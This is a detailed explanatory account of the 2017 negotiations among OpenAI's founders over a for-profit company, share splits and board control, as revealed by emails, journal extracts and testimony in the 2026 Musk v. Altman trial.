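# The 2017–2018 OpenAI negotiations over a for-profit entity and who would control it

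## Why OpenAI's founders discussed a for-profit, and how the papers became public

The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it as a nonprofit research laboratory on 11 December 2015. In the second half of 2017, four of them tried to set up a for-profit company to pay for the lab's work, and fell out over who would control it. Elon Musk, an early and large donor, left the board in February 2018. Six years later he sued, and most of what outsiders now know about the 2017 talks comes from emails, text messages and private notes that the two sides released during the dispute.

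Five people appear often in these papers. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), which invests in young companies, and later became OpenAI's chief executive. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever ran the lab day to day. Brockman hired and managed the team, and Sutskever, who had come from Google, led the research. Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and the others. She later sat on OpenAI's board and had children with Musk, so neither side can fully treat her as a neutral witness.

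### The founding form

OpenAI was Altman's idea. In May 2015 he asked Musk whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", because he thought somebody would build the technology and didn't want Google to be first. The results would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would earn what people earn at a successful startup. In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, govern it. Researchers would get shares in YC's companies, so that their financial gains would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the court papers and OpenAI's own posts, is the easiest place to read the early emails.

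On November 20, Altman sent Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with Musk, Altman and Sutskever on the board and two outsiders to be added later. Musk replied the same day that the lab should be independent of YC, and that paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC stock muddled their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

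*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) begins its timeline with this email, as evidence that Musk questioned the nonprofit from the start. He did question it, but in one line of a short email, for a reason related to staff pay, and he doesn't seem to have insisted on a change. On 8 December he sent Altman a draft opening for the public announcement that described OpenAI as a nonprofit with no obligation to generate financial returns and ended with the belief that "the goal and the structure are right". OpenAI left that draft out of its timeline.

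Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that sounded hopeless next to Google or Facebook and told them to announce $1 billion, adding, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The nonprofit received far less. OpenAI's earlier post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), reports less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The figure given at trial for Musk's contribution was $38 million. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes it as an investment, but it was a donation, because the nonprofit had no shares to sell him.

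### The computing bill

In 2016 the lab worried mostly about paying salaries, since Google and Facebook could outbid it for almost anyone. Computing costs looked manageable. That September, Altman forwarded terms from Microsoft under which OpenAI would get $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

In two emails the next summer, Sutskever argued that a lab now needed far more computers to compete. On 12 June 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that a big cluster of machines had once let a lab run more experiments but could not speed up any single one, so a university could keep up with Google. Recent work by several groups had changed this. A lab could now join hundreds of GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training neural networks) and run one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time. He attributed 95% of progress to running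 big experiments quickly, and said the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of ten to a hundred.

His example was Dota 2, a competitive video game that OpenAI's programs were learning to play. Each experiment on the simple one-against-one version already used more than a thousand processor cores, and the full five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

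The second email, on 12 July, had the subject line "The business of building AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Sutskever argued that breakthroughs in AI had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose their train of thought if they wait longer for a result. Hardware therefore limited what anyone could discover, because it determined how much training fit into those ten days. He conceded that several key ideas were still missing but argued that, judging by history, people would probably find them once the machines were fast enough. He wrote that rivals had the machines, estimating that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000.

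OpenAI had 600, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the following year. He also wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 and get exclusive access to new chips, possibly those of a startup called Cerebras. He thought hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI would ultimately require less than $10 billion of hardware. He called funding the biggest piece outside the lab's direct control.

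Donors could probably have provided the $18 million mentioned in that email, but $10 billion is about 260 times everything Musk ever gave. The larger figure makes a nonprofit look inadequate, but it was a forecast, and Sutskever showed no working for it in the published text. He was not forecasting cautiously, since in the same email he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. OpenAI later enlarged the figure a little, writing in its March 2024 post that everyone had come to understand the need for "billions of dollars per year". In July 2017 Sutskever was talking about less than $10 billion of hardware in all.

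### July and August 2017: towards a for-profit

The day after Sutskever's email, Brockman met Musk to discuss merging OpenAI with Cerebras. That evening he texted Zilis that the conversation had "turned into talking about structure". He wrote that Musk had said the nonprofit was definitely right early on but "may not be the right one now", and added that he and Sutskever agreed. This is Brockman's account of what Musk said, so it calls for some caution, but he wrote it within hours, for his own side's convenience and long before any lawsuit, to the person best placed to check it with Musk. Brockman also wrote that Musk was setting off for Sun Valley to ask someone for a donation, so Musk had not yet given up on charitable funding.

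On 21 July Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, he wrote, and this was "maybe another reason to change course". The word "another" suggests that a change of course was already under discussion. Brockman replied that he agreed completely and set out a path in three stages:

1. an AI research nonprofit, until the end of 2017
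2. a for-profit doing AI research and hardware, from 2018
3. a government project, at a date he marked with question marks

Musk neither accepted nor rejected this in writing. He proposed a call that weekend to discuss "a tentative game plan" of his own with them.

On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-against-one Dota. That night Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." He didn't name the step in the part of the message that OpenAI published. He very likely meant creating a for-profit, given the July exchange and that the founders spent the next six weeks negotiating shares and board seats in a new company.

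By mid-August, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were all willing to explore a for-profit, and each knew that the others were. Altman's position is less clear. His name is missing from the July exchanges as published, and he appears in August only as someone Musk wrote to. Nobody had yet written down any terms. OpenAI's description of this period, that "we and Elon agreed" on a for-profit as the next step, is fair about the direction but implies a more settled agreement than the emails show.

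### How the papers came out

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, and took the case to federal court that August. The documents became public in batches, each released to serve someone's purpose.

| Date | What came out | Who chose the contents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2024 | OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, with a few emails in support | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | Emails among the founders from 2015 onwards, in the court file | Musk's lawyers |
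| 13 December 2024 | OpenAI's post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a timeline with emails and text messages | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Extracts from Brockman's private journal, then a reply from OpenAI | Musk's lawyers, then OpenAI |
| April and May 2026 | Testimony and exhibits at the trial in Oakland | Both sides, within the judge's rulings |

Each party chose what to publish and what to cut, and some of the cuts make the record harder to interpret. In the December post, black bars cover the end of Sutskever's July email, a long passage directly below Brockman's three stages, and the opening of Musk's "triggering event" message. The post's summary quotes Musk's November 2015 email but replaces his complaint about YC stock with an ellipsis, so a remark about incentives reads as a broader objection to nonprofits. The full email appears below the summary. The text of the March post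 quotes Sutskever telling Musk in January 2016 that it would be fine not to "share the science" as AI came closer, but omits the end of his sentence, where he called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, for the sake of recruitment.

This means that a document's absence proves very little, but it doesn't make the published words unreliable. No one seriously disputes that the founders wrote them.

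### The two readings, and the verdict

Musk says that Altman and Brockman misled him into funding a charity they meant to turn into a business, and then grew rich from it. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity". Musk testified that he had given them $38 million of "essentially free funding" for what became an $800 billion company (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*).

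OpenAI says Musk agreed in 2017 that the lab needed a for-profit entity, asked for most of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive's job, and left when the others refused. According to PBS's summary, the co-founders responded to his lawsuit by saying he had known of the plans all along.

The papers from the summer of 2017 are evidence against the simplest version of Musk's story, in which the others kept the idea of a for-profit from him. Brockman explicitly described the idea to him on 21 July 2017 and gave a start date. The papers don't rule out a narrower version, in which the others assured Musk after the talks collapsed in September that they would stay a nonprofit, and didn't mean it. Brockman's journal matters mainly for judging whether that version is true.

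The court never chose between the accounts. Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. On the eve of trial he dropped the fraud claims, which left two, according to Fortune (2026): breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else). A claim that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, had aided the breach depended on the first. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case into a phase on liability and, if necessary, one on remedies. According to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, she also limited the jury to an advisory role, which left her free to adopt or reject its verdict. Musk wanted $134 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman removed from the board, and an end to the for-profit structure.

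In closing arguments, both sides focused mostly on honesty. Molo told the jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Eddy, for OpenAI, answered that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman and that nothing supported Musk. After deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors decided the case on timeliness, finding unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the others, Local News Matters reported.

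OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk came before the legal cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021 for one count, 5 August 2022 for another and 14 November 2021 for a third. The first two are exactly three and two years before Musk filed in federal court. The jurors answered only the questions about these time limits on the verdict form, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out, so neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether anyone had deceived Musk or misused his donations. James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, complained in Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* that the case had ended on a question of dates.

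Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers had already hinted that he would struggle there. The date the deadline ran out was a question of fact, and she thought the evidence for the jury's answer was so substantial that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. Eight days after the verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026). How far the appeal had got by December 2026 is unclear.

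## The proposals on shares and board seats, August and September 2017

When Musk sent his "triggering event" message on 11 August, the founders broadly agreed that they wanted a for-profit. They hadn't agreed on who would own it or who would control its board, and control was harder to settle.

Musk's staff began the paperwork in August. Zilis wrote to Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, that "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the trial exhibits. She didn't yet know who would lead the company, but she knew that Brockman "100% doesn't want to run it". Birchall confirmed that Musk had given the nonprofit $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017.

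### Zilis's memo of 28 August

On the last weekend of August, Brockman asked Zilis to talk a few things through, and Sutskever joined them. Just after midnight on the 28th she emailed Musk what the two had told her, sorted into seven open questions. She added that she wasn't advocating any of it. The questions, which the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces in full, were roughly these:

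1. Who controls the company at first? Did Musk require absolute control, or could everyone else together, perhaps on a broader board, overrule him?
2. How long would his control last, and what would follow it?
3. How much time did he want to spend on the company, and how much could he really afford?
4. What would he do with that time? Brockman and Sutskever felt confident about software but not about hardware, and hoped he would help there.
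5. How should his control relate to his time?
6. How should they split the shares? Brockman leaned towards equal shares, and the two thought the proposed pool for employees was too small.
7. How much money should they raise? They wanted much more than $100 million, because they expected the data centre alone to cost that.

Zilis marked the second question as non-negotiable for them. They wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would hold absolute power over AGI if the company built it. In August the two were willing to let Musk run the company for an initial two to three years, but they wanted a guarantee that power over it would then be spread out, whatever had happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in the meantime.

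On the fifth question, the founders would accept Musk spending less time and having less control, or more of both, but not less time with more control. They feared he wouldn't have the context to make correct decisions, a practical worry because he already had two large companies to run. Musk later justified his control by the money he was putting in, which was not part of the founders' rule.

Zilis told Musk that she disagreed with Brockman about equal shares, but that Brockman was open to other arguments. Brockman had pointed out that Sutskever had in some ways already contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google. Zilis guessed that Brockman and Sutskever would be satisfied if Musk spent five to ten hours a week on the company and had near full control, the company raised between $200 million and $1 billion, and the two of them each got somewhat more than a tenth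 of Musk's stake.

Musk replied seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company ..." He didn't address any of the seven questions, but he now had the founders' condition in writing, more than three weeks before they objected directly to his terms on 20 September.

### Brockman's account of the August meeting

Brockman testified to the jury in May 2026 that a meeting in late August 2017 ended badly. He gave this account almost nine years after the meeting, as a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion.

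Before the meeting, Musk had given Brockman and Sutskever new Tesla Model 3 cars. "It felt like he was buttering us up," Brockman testified, according to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Sutskever, an amateur artist, had brought Musk a painting of a Tesla in return. The founders proposed sharing control. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk thought for several minutes, answered "I decline", stormed around the table, seized the painting, and turned at the door to ask, "When will you be departing OpenAI?" Brockman said he thought Musk was going to hit him. He also said that Musk threatened to withhold funding until they decided what to do.

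AFP's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) describes the quarrel as one about absolute control, while Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk was angry about both control and shares. Evidence from the time supports the account of the threat about money. Later in August, Birchall told Musk that he had held off on the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding off. Brockman's suspicion about the cars looks weaker, because Musk had offered them on 21 July, before anyone had put terms on paper. He offered them as thanks for the team's work, in the same thread as his remark about changing course. Musk testified the week before Brockman did, and it is unclear whether he has ever responded to the account of the meeting.

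### Who would own what

The talks had resumed by 4 September. That evening, Zilis and Brockman exchanged texts, and one of them wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" per cent. OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis, but the email archive lists Brockman as its author.

OpenAI, which identified the two senders by colour when it published the thread, is almost certainly right that Zilis wrote the line. A few messages earlier, the same sender had referred to "your overrule provision". The idea of overruling Musk came from Brockman and Sutskever, so the sender was talking to Brockman. Whoever transcribed the thread for the archive seems to have swapped the two names throughout. The line is better evidence of Musk's position than if Brockman had written it, because Zilis was Musk's go-between, but it is still her impression rather than his own words.

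The clearest figures come from a table Birchall emailed to Musk in September, showing what percentage each shareholder would own. The Verge reports the first four holdings below, and the last is the remainder.

| Holder | Proposed share |
|---|---|
| Musk | 51.20% |
| Altman | 11.01% |
| Brockman | 11.01% |
| Sutskever | 11.01% |
| Everyone else | 15.77% |

The table also included a reserve for employees and a proposed amount for each named early employee. The Verge mentions no other holder, so the whole 15.77% was very probably for staff.

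Birchall called it a tidier version of the table "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". So Brockman and Sutskever had themselves proposed giving Musk more than half of the shares. Brockman had given up on holding as much as Musk, but he kept the other three equal to one another. Each would have held about a fifth as much as Musk, up from the tenth that Zilis had started from. Musk may have lowered his demand as well. Altman testified that an early number from Musk was 90% and that it "then softened, but it always was a majority", according to *Sam Altman says Elon Musk wanted 90 percent of OpenAI*.

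Musk rejected at least one version. In September, Brockman sent him a share table for approval, along with notes on how much each founder could invest, and Musk answered, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this." It is unclear whether this was the table that included the 51.20% figure.

Musk would have lost so thin a majority if the new company had raised much money by selling shares to others, because issuing new shares reduces each existing owner's percentage. Selling others shares amounting to 2.4% of the enlarged total would have put him just below half, and selling 20% would have left him with about 41%. But owning shares was separate from running the company. Brockman's understanding on 4 September was that "all the power rests with the board", and he asked Zilis what power, if any, a percentage of the shares carried. She called the majority a "moot point".

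### The board

The formula under discussion that evening gave Musk three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger. Sutskever then suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. With half the seats, Musk could have blocked any decision, but he would have needed a vote from one of the other three to pass one.

Musk replied "Sounds good" at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September, but asked for a fourth seat. Under his plan, the Preferred A round (the first large sale of shares to investors, with most going to Musk) would carry the right to appoint four directors. Holders of ordinary shares would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Each new lead investor or ally would "likely" bring another director, and the founders would add some independent ones, until the board had 12 members, or more probably 16. Nobody could join or leave unless all but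 one of the existing directors agreed.

Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Readers can easily check this by counting board votes if they assume that a simple majority decides ordinary business, that Musk's four appointees vote with him, and that he doesn't choose any of the directors who join later.

| Directors | Musk's four seats | Votes needed to win | Extra votes Musk would need | Consents needed to add a director |
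|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 9 | 5 | 15 |

Musk worked out the last row himself. With 16 directors, he and the three founders would have seven votes between them. He called his own quarter of the votes his "min comfort level". He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board was "truly against us".

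If the board grew, Musk's control would indeed change quickly. One new director would leave him with half the votes, and a second would leave him outnumbered. But as the last column shows, six of the seven directors had to agree to add an eighth, so any two could prevent it, and Musk would appoint four. He could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked and won every ordinary vote by four to three.

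Any two of the three founders could also block new members, which would have stopped Musk from filling the board with friends. But the veto helped them much less than it helped him, because if both sides used it, the board would stay at seven members and he would keep his majority. They also couldn't vote out one of his appointees, since removal needed the same consent.

Musk would have had a strong reason to let the board grow, because the company needed far more money than he had been giving and large investors would probably have insisted on seats. His email could also mean that a lead investor was entitled to a seat and that the existing directors could object only to the particular person. But he wrote only "likely", which is weak wording for an entitlement, and a board with a Musk majority would presumably have decided whether to take the investor's money.

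Brockman and Sutskever had asked in August for a fixed date, which would have solved the problem, but Musk's email didn't contain one. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but was unwilling to sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The email is consistent with Altman's testimony but can't confirm the refusal. Musk wrote that he was "super tired", called the plan approximately right and asked whether it seemed reasonable, so he was not presenting a finished contract.

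### The B-corp

Musk went ahead with the company before the terms were settled. The founders wanted a "B-corp", their name for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) contains notes of a September call in which Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed on this form.

According to the notes, Musk called the project his top priority for the coming weeks and wanted to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is either a B-corp or an ordinary C corp. He said they must "not lose moral high ground". Sutskever raised the option of keeping the nonprofit and adding a C corp, but he preferred a new entity that would be beholden to the mission, which a C corp would not be. Musk agreed and said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman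 brought it up. He would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form". Sutskever had no opinion on that, so long as the main entity had "something fundamentally philanthropic" about it. They agreed to keep the name OpenAI, and Musk promised to start on the B-corp the next day.

Both sides have since overstated what these notes show. Musk's lawyers used the phrase about a philanthropic endeavour to claim that he had insisted OpenAI remain one, but omitted that he was describing a move away from the nonprofit form. OpenAI replied that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", which it describes as a public benefit corporation controlled and partly owned by a nonprofit. But nobody in the published notes proposed that the nonprofit should control anything. Musk's board plan gave the nonprofit no seats, and if employees held the remaining 15.77% of the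 shares, it would have owned none of the company.

Musk texted Zilis and others that September that they should get going on the B-corp, "as I promised Greg and Ilya", and added that he still hadn't heard from Altman. On Musk's instructions, Birchall then registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was incorporated on 15 September, two days after the board email.

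Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged at trial that he had ordered the filing, but described the 2017 discussions as "brainstorming". They were further along than that word suggests, because by mid-September the founders had a share table to two decimal places, a board plan with voting rules and a registered company. But they had no agreement, and registering the company did not commit anyone to terms for issuing its shares.

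### The trial testimony against the terms

Musk told the jury that if he was providing almost all the money, "it seems like initial control would make sense", and that he would lose that control as other investors came in. He compared this with Tesla, where he started with a majority and now has around 15% (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*).

The first half of this argument holds up well. Musk was to provide most of the new money, and Brockman and Sutskever accepted the principle when they offered him a majority of the shares. Tesla is also a fair comparison for the shares. To go from 51.20% of the shares to 15%, Musk would have had to let others acquire about 71% of the company, which is plausible for a business that needed billions. The comparison fails for the board, because his right to appoint four of the seven directors did not depend on his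 percentage of the shares.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given no assurance that he would ever give up his majority on the board. He had written that his control would change quickly, but OpenAI cut those words when it quoted the sentence in the summary of its 2024 timeline. However, he had not offered the others a way to hold him to it. OpenAI's usual phrase, "absolute control", is a little too strong, because under the plan he could not have added or removed a director without some of the founders' votes.

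Musk's testimony is least consistent with the documents on the role of the nonprofit. He told the jury that a for-profit may help a nonprofit but "can't become the main thing". But in September 2017 he was planning a for-profit that would take over OpenAI's name, while the nonprofit would survive "in some form".

OpenAI also relies on Musk's spoken statements. Its claim that he demanded to be chief executive has decent support, because the founders described the demand to him in their written objection of 20 September. The board email doesn't mention the title. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* reports that when Musk was asked at trial who would be chief executive, he replied "I don't recall", though he remembered talk of making himself and Altman co-chairs.

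OpenAI reports that Musk said on a call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. This claim is harder to assess because neither of OpenAI's posts includes notes of the call. If Musk did say this, it explains why he wanted a large stake, but not why he wanted a fourth seat on the board. A 51.20% stake would have been worth $80 billion once the company was worth about $156 billion.

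Altman testified that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk answered with something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called the moment "hair-raising". He also recalled Musk saying that he hadn't thought about it much, which makes the remark sound more like an improvised answer than a plan. In its January post, OpenAI described Musk as "talking about his children controlling AGI", which is much stronger. Still, the founders had reason to ask, because Musk's email attached the four seats to a class of shares. Shares can ordinarily pass to heirs, so without a further clause his family might have inherited the right to appoint those directors.

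Brockman testified that the equity was important but that Musk's desire for control was the issue they could not solve, Piedmont Exedra reported. The documents support this in part. In August he and Sutskever had asked for a guaranteed end to Musk's control, and by September they had conceded a majority of the shares. But by their own account of 20 September, Altman held firm on control while they were ready to drop the question. Altman told the jury that Musk's insistence on complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable", according to Bloomberg. He also objected to the share split because it didn't reflect the work he and the others had done, and said he "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya".

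Musk testified that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), and he believed that Altman had first supported the proposal and then turned Brockman and Sutskever against it. He had some reason to think a deal was close, because the September call had gone warmly and OpenAI admits that it "came close to accepting Elon's terms". But his terms for the board were still a proposal a week before the talks collapsed, when he ended his email of 13 September with "Lmk if above seems reasonable".

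## The "Honest Thoughts" email and the disputed return to the nonprofit

Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk's terms in writing a week after his board email of 13 September. They said they had nearly accepted the terms the day before they wrote.

### The email of 20 September

Sutskever sent the email to Musk and Altman at 2:08 p.m. under the subject line "Honest Thoughts" and signed it for Brockman and himself. The two had been weighing a final commitment, which involved a non-solicit agreement (a promise not to recruit an organisation's staff after leaving it). They then realised they had been withholding several concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

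Most of the email is addressed to Musk. Sutskever and Brockman said they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up shares and personal control and let him fire them easily. But they said they had been "careless" about what control of the company would mean for the world if it succeeded. The terms, they wrote, gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while saying he hated the job. They feared that he would keep his control once the company made real progress, even if he didn't intend to at the time.

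Musk had evidently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because, they said, a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Musk also feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, when they could design one that prevented it.

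This argument is about what the terms would have let Musk do, whatever his intentions. It fits his board plan, under which he could have kept four of seven votes for as long as he liked. Sutskever and Brockman added two smaller worries. The first was that Musk seemed likely to buy the chip startup Cerebras through Tesla, which owed its shareholders a return. The second was that only Altman had acted as a real counterweight to Musk. They had been ready to "sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug", while Altman did not give in.

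In the email's shorter section, addressed to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that he had always had good answers when they were stuck, but that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity a model is trained to minimize, and here they meant what he was really after. They didn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since the reasons he gave kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

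These lines are directed at Altman, but they are easy to mistake for more criticism of Musk, who also wanted to be chief executive. OpenAI's 2024 copy has the heading "Sam" above them, but the version in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* lacks it. California Insider reported that at trial Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman about a "fixation" with being chief executive and cited an email from Brockman and Sutskever. It was very probably this email.

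Last, the two criticised themselves for letting the hope of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said this was why they hadn't pushed on control, because they "thought that our equity is good enough". They also admitted, "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation." They asked all four founders to meet that day.

### The replies

Musk answered nine minutes later, telling the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he would be a fool giving them free money to create a startup. "Discussions are over," he wrote. At 3:08 p.m. he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman replied at 9:17 the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit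 structure!"

These times come from the court version of the emails, in which Altman replied 19 hours after Musk said he would fund OpenAI only as a nonprofit. OpenAI's copy stamps all three replies 2:17 p.m., which makes Altman's look immediate. The 19-hour gap helps Musk's lawyers, who treat the message as an assurance, because it shows Altman had time to think. But Musk had asked the others to commit to staying, and Altman told him only which structure he liked.

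Musk's funding threat changed little at first, because Birchall had been withholding the quarterly $5 million since August. It still mattered because Musk had been a major source of OpenAI's money. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said that November that he had been giving 70% of the cash. But he kept covering the office rent until September 2020, and just under $10 million of the $38 million he gave reached OpenAI after he left the board.

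### Control or money

OpenAI interprets the email as a refusal to let one man control AGI because doing so would conflict with its mission. Musk told the jury that the others had gone back on agreed terms and wanted as many of the shares as possible.

The email supports OpenAI's stated reason for the refusal. In it, Sutskever and Brockman did not ask for a larger stake and offered to give up shares. They admitted to financial motives, but said the prospect of money had made them too willing to accept Musk's control. That would better explain why they nearly agreed on 19 September than why they objected on the 20th.

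Musk has a fair complaint about how Sutskever and Brockman negotiated. They nearly made a "final commitment" while hiding their main objection, so he could reasonably have believed he had a deal. But they were returning to a condition he had known about since Zilis's memo in August.

Brockman's private journal is much better evidence for Musk's view of their motives. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote during the talks, and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". So Brockman was weighing his own fortune as well as control, and he counted the money as a reason to refuse. The judge and Fortune (2026) date the passage to September 2017, while Local News Matters dates the line about $1 billion to August.

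Molo relied heavily on that line. Brockman testified that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that Brockman's stake was now worth close to $30 billion and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

In the "Honest Thoughts" email, Brockman and Sutskever asked for a different distribution of power in the new company and ended by discussing how "the company that we'll create" could survive the pressures ahead. They did not ask to remain a nonprofit. Musk brought that option back in his reply, after months of planning a for-profit. OpenAI's summary of the exchange quotes his line "Discussions are over" but omits his sentence about continuing as a nonprofit, which appears only in the full email below the summary.

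### What the founders told Musk afterwards

On the morning of 22 September, Zilis emailed Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure". She added that they knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't "go off doing something else". The guarantee, which they had not yet given, was therefore about the two men staying.

That evening she passed on Altman's views:

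- He was "great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it".
- He had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. He needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.
- Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.
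- A donor called Holden, presumably Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Holden hadn't firmly committed.
- Almost everyone on the staff had now heard that the for-profit was not happening.

Altman probably meant what he said that week, since he had a possible donor who wanted a nonprofit and the staff had heard the same message as Musk. But he was describing a preference, and at the time he wasn't sure he would stay involved.

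According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some period, and signing a non-solicit agreement. By OpenAI's account, they considered this but never agreed, because they doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and feared that Musk could start a competitor without consequence. They also asked Zilis whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible. She replied that Musk had said it could be, but not for the next six to nine months.

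The post includes no document from October, so the details depend on OpenAI's account. The central claim, that the two didn't accept Musk's terms, has better support. In November Brockman was still debating in his journal whether they could say they were committed, which he is unlikely to have done if they had already agreed to those terms. If Zilis reported Musk's position correctly, Musk hadn't ruled out a for-profit either.

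### Brockman's journal for 6 November

Musk's lawyers quoted short passages from the journal, and OpenAI answered with longer extracts, in which those passages read differently. The entry for 6 November 2017 first describes a discussion among Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about Musk's interest in building AI inside Tesla, then a breakfast between Brockman and Sutskever, and later a meeting with Musk.

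| Quoted by Musk's lawyers | Surrounding text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | Sutskever had said that he could be happy in the nonprofit. Brockman added that it was "not super clear how we get there". | Shows a preference rather than a worked-out plan |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | Brockman next drafted what to say instead: they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". | Shows him avoiding a promise |
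| Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" | A few lines earlier: "the true answer is that we want him out". | Makes the passage worse for Brockman |
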